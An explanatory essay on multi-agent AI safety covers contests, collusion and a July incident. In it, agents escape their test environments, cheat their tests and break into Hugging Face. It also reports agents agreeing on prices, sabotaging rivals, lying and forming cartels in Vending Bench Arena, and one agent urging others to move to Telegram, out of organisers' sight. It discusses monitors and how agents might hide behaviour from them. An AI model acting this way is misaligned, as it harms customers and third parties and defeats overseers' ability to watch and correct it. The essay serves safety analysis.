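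Performance is a reasonable criterion, but nobody asked the user, who might have chosen Go or TypeScript because her colleagues could maintain the code. People who organise contests can also have a conflict of interest. In CodeClash, the choice of games alone changed which model came first, so an agent that proposes the rules of a contest could choose rules that favour it.

Besides rivalry, these conflicts required two conditions: the agents could all alter the same program and each other's accounts, and nobody had told them what to do if their instructions clashed. On EinsteinArena, two agents can compete for first place, but neither can delete the other's arrangement of balls. The simplest protection against sabotage in a contest is to let entrants read each other's work but not change it.

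### Rivals that agreed on prices

Competing agents may also cooperate against everyone else's interests. Anthropic had three to eight agents run rival shops that paid the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of this game, customers buy from the cheapest shop, so the shops undercut each other until almost no profit is left.

With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Collusion can be rational. Suppose three shops share a profit of 30 in each round, or 10 each. A shop that slightly undercuts the others can take nearly all 30 once, but if they respond by selling at cost, it earns nothing afterwards. A shop that keeps to the agreement earns as much in three rounds and continues to earn after that. With eight shops, matching the one-time gain would take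 eight rounds, so agreements should be harder to maintain in a larger group.

Anthropic reports that agents still colluded when it removed the private channel. They could see each other's prices on a public list and matched them exactly. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because copies of one model with the same costs may choose the same price independently. Fierce competition would also make prices equal, though close to cost.

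Similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do. The agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

In a mathematics contest with a verifier, collusion could delay a record or divide a prize unfairly, but the verifier would still reject an invalid arrangement. Collusion is more dangerous when agents check each other, as they would in the contest that Oyama and colleagues propose. It is also a problem for AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two models argue before a judge. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that debate depends on the two models being real opponents, and gives a formal way to assess whether several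 agents are acting as if they were one agent with one goal. Such a test could help contest organisers, who can't tell from a list of names how many independent competitors they have.

### Whether safe agents can form an unsafe group

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published a general argument about such cases in August. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that safety often fails to carry over from agents to groups. His argument goes roughly as follows:

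1. Laboratories mostly test and monitor agents one at a time.
2. A group can do things that none of its members could or would do alone.
3. Copies of a model tend to go wrong in the same circumstances, and harmful ideas can spread between them.
4. Groups that form without permission tend to have more ambitious goals than their members.
5. Testing agents separately therefore doesn't show that a group of them is safe, and the unsafe groups may be more dangerous than their members.

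Anderson found few tests of groups of agents in system cards, the documents in which developers report their safety tests. Anderson did find some basic ones for Claude Opus 5, as well as Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

To support the claim that groups can do what individuals can't, he cites a 2025 spying campaign in which hackers divided the work among several Claude agents so that each agent's part looked harmless. He also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each accept human correction and still form a group that doesn't. For example, one agent might stop when told to, but another could pick up its notes and carry on. During the July incident, the agent that started the main message board handed its research to a newcomer with a larger budget.

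However, when Anthropic compared coordinating agents with separate ones in a search for software flaws, the two did about as well per token in the core code. Anderson replies that speed and coordination matter more in a real attack, because the attackers can act before the defenders respond. This is plausible, but the July incident can't confirm it because there was no comparison group.

The claim about agents failing together fits what Anthropic saw when separate agents chose the same branch name and story title. It is less certain how strongly agents lead each other astray. Anderson concedes that the July agents may have been easy to persuade because they were already cheating when they found the board. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that it is easy at present to stop harmful ideas from spreading between agents. He suggests this may only mean that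 realistic harmful ideas are hard to simulate.

The claim about ambition has the least support. Anderson reasons that agents with ambitious goals recruit more because they need more help, and that the groups that survive attempts to stop them will be the most persistent. But the July group never tried to do more than pass its tests, and Anderson calls the evidence mixed. His example of persistence is the message board, which returned after OpenAI unknowingly erased it. But METR found that the agent that set up the new main board didn't know about an earlier one from the same day, so agents with similar tasks and tools could have kept reinventing the board without any group surviving. Anderson needs the claim about ambition only to conclude that the groups become more dangerous, not that separate tests are insufficient.

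Many of the agents in the July incident were trying to cheat before they met, so it isn't a clear case of safe agents forming an unsafe group. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) is closer to a direct test, because it studied teams of agents pursuing a business goal without prompts designed to defeat their safety training. According to Anderson's summary, the teams often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

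*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studied such settings and suggests that a team can be unsafe even if no agent has bad intentions, because each agent keeps to its own role and none looks after the safety of the whole. For example, an agent that handles complaints may know that a product is dangerous but see the advertisements as another agent's job. Teams behaved more like the single agent when their members knew the overall safety goals and had the authority to act on them. If this holds more widely, unsafe group behaviour is often an organisational problem that people can correct without retraining the model.

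Giving every agent more authority has its own risks, as the three agents with control of one program showed. Training agents to withstand hostile ones can also go too far. Anderson reports that after Claude received such training, it lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and other training specific to business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8.

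### Entrants nobody can identify

EinsteinArena lets an agent register without naming its owner. If such an agent posts something harmful, the organisers can delete the post but may have nobody to contact. They could ask for the owner's name and keep it private. First Proof had a similar arrangement, in which the organisers knew who had entered but kept the referees blind to it. Students and hobbyists could still compete under invented names, but some people who can't or won't identify themselves to the organisers would stay away.

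### Instructions from other agents

Any agent that reads a shared board may mistake a post for an instruction. Hugging Face reports that during the Gemma challenge, one agent asked everyone to move to Telegram, an outside messaging service, and another agent stopped the move. An attacker who moved the conversation there could have given agents instructions that the organisers couldn't see.

A filter for harmful language, like the one on EinsteinArena, would probably miss such a post, because neither an invitation to another service nor the word "GO" is harmful in itself. Organisers can instead make it obvious which instructions are theirs, for example by publishing them where entrants can't write, as the Gemma challenge did. They can then tell agents to treat everything else as information.

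Agents differ in how well they handle false information. Anthropic had one agent make 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, without telling the agent that any source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy dropped to 62%. An open contest admits both stronger and weaker agents, and those that handle false information worst may be the ones that pass on a bad instruction.

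### Choosing problems and allowing agents to stop

A better arrangement of balls is harmless in anybody's hands, but an open contest to find new ways to break into widely used software would give every entrant each working method before anyone had repaired the flaw. The organizers of such a contest need to know who the entrants are and keep the results sealed. They can also direct effort towards protection, as DARPA did by giving three times as many points for repairing a flaw as for demonstrating one.

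As with the tasks that set off the July incident, nobody can be sure that even harmless open problems are solvable. A Hadamard matrix of order 668, for example, might not have existed. An agent that can only succeed or fail may keep trying increasingly doubtful methods, and in the Gemma challenge some agents met the quality limit without preserving quality. Organisers can't remove impossible problems from a list of open ones, but they can give agents an acceptable way to stop. First Proof's third round did this by scoring a blank page above a wrong proof. A spending limit, like Epoch's $300, also ends a hopeless search before the agent has had days to look for a workaround.

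### Rewards that discourage sharing

A leaderboard credits whoever comes first, so an owner may prefer to keep a good idea private until the last day. Anderson worries that if training rewards whichever agent contributes most to a shared project, and the agents can see each other's work, they may learn to disguise their contributions so that nobody can take them. This would also make the work harder for people to check. Anderson's concern is a prediction, and the agents in the Gemma challenge shared a good deal despite the leaderboard.

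Paying for useful contributions, as in TopCoder's open group, reduces the incentive to hide them but also gives agents a reason to exaggerate them. Records of which solutions each agent opened would be harder to falsify than the agents' own claims, if the organisers keep those records where agents can't alter them.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

In July, OpenAI had trained the models, chosen the test and run the agents, so it clearly had to respond. In an open contest, one company may train the model, another may host the contest, and a student may run the agent, which may act on a post from somebody else's agent. If the student's agent then attacks an outside company, each party could blame another.

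A practical rule is to make each party responsible for what it can control. Only the owner can limit what an agent may do on her machine and stop it when something goes wrong. The organisers control the board, the rules and the choice of problem. The developer can make the model less likely to join a stranger's attack. With enough records, this rule determines who should have acted, though not who would have to pay for the damage. Hugging Face wants full logs in future contests so that it can trace contributions to agents and people, and these logs would also help to trace harm.

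Even one company can fail to act on what its own staff know. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or didn't act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board. The staff who handled an outage in early July didn't understand what those messages meant, repaired the affected service and let the tests resume. A contest therefore needs a named person who receives such warnings and has the power to stop the agents.

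### Safeguards since July

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

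By November, the monitoring covered most uses of OpenAI's models inside and outside the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that isolated environments alone couldn't contain its most capable models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the monitoring requires about 20% more computing during development. A student who enters one agent in a contest is unlikely to pay for a second model to watch it, so organisers may have to provide the monitoring.

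OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay favours the system because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitors. A separate case in September, when a model reached the internet during training, is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later. These figures come from OpenAI and don't show how often the system misses something.

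OpenAI is also training its models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This addresses two of the causes it identified, but Claude's behaviour in Vending Bench Arena is a reason to check that making agents wary doesn't also make them ruthless. Anderson cautions against relying on another model to penalise bad behaviour during training, because agents may learn to hide it from that model. He recommends a monitor from a different model family than the agents it watches, so that they are less likely to fail together.

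METR wants outside investigators to examine future incidents in more depth than it could in July. The Decoder reports that they would check whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address the causes. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months, with a shorter inquiry first to establish the basic facts.
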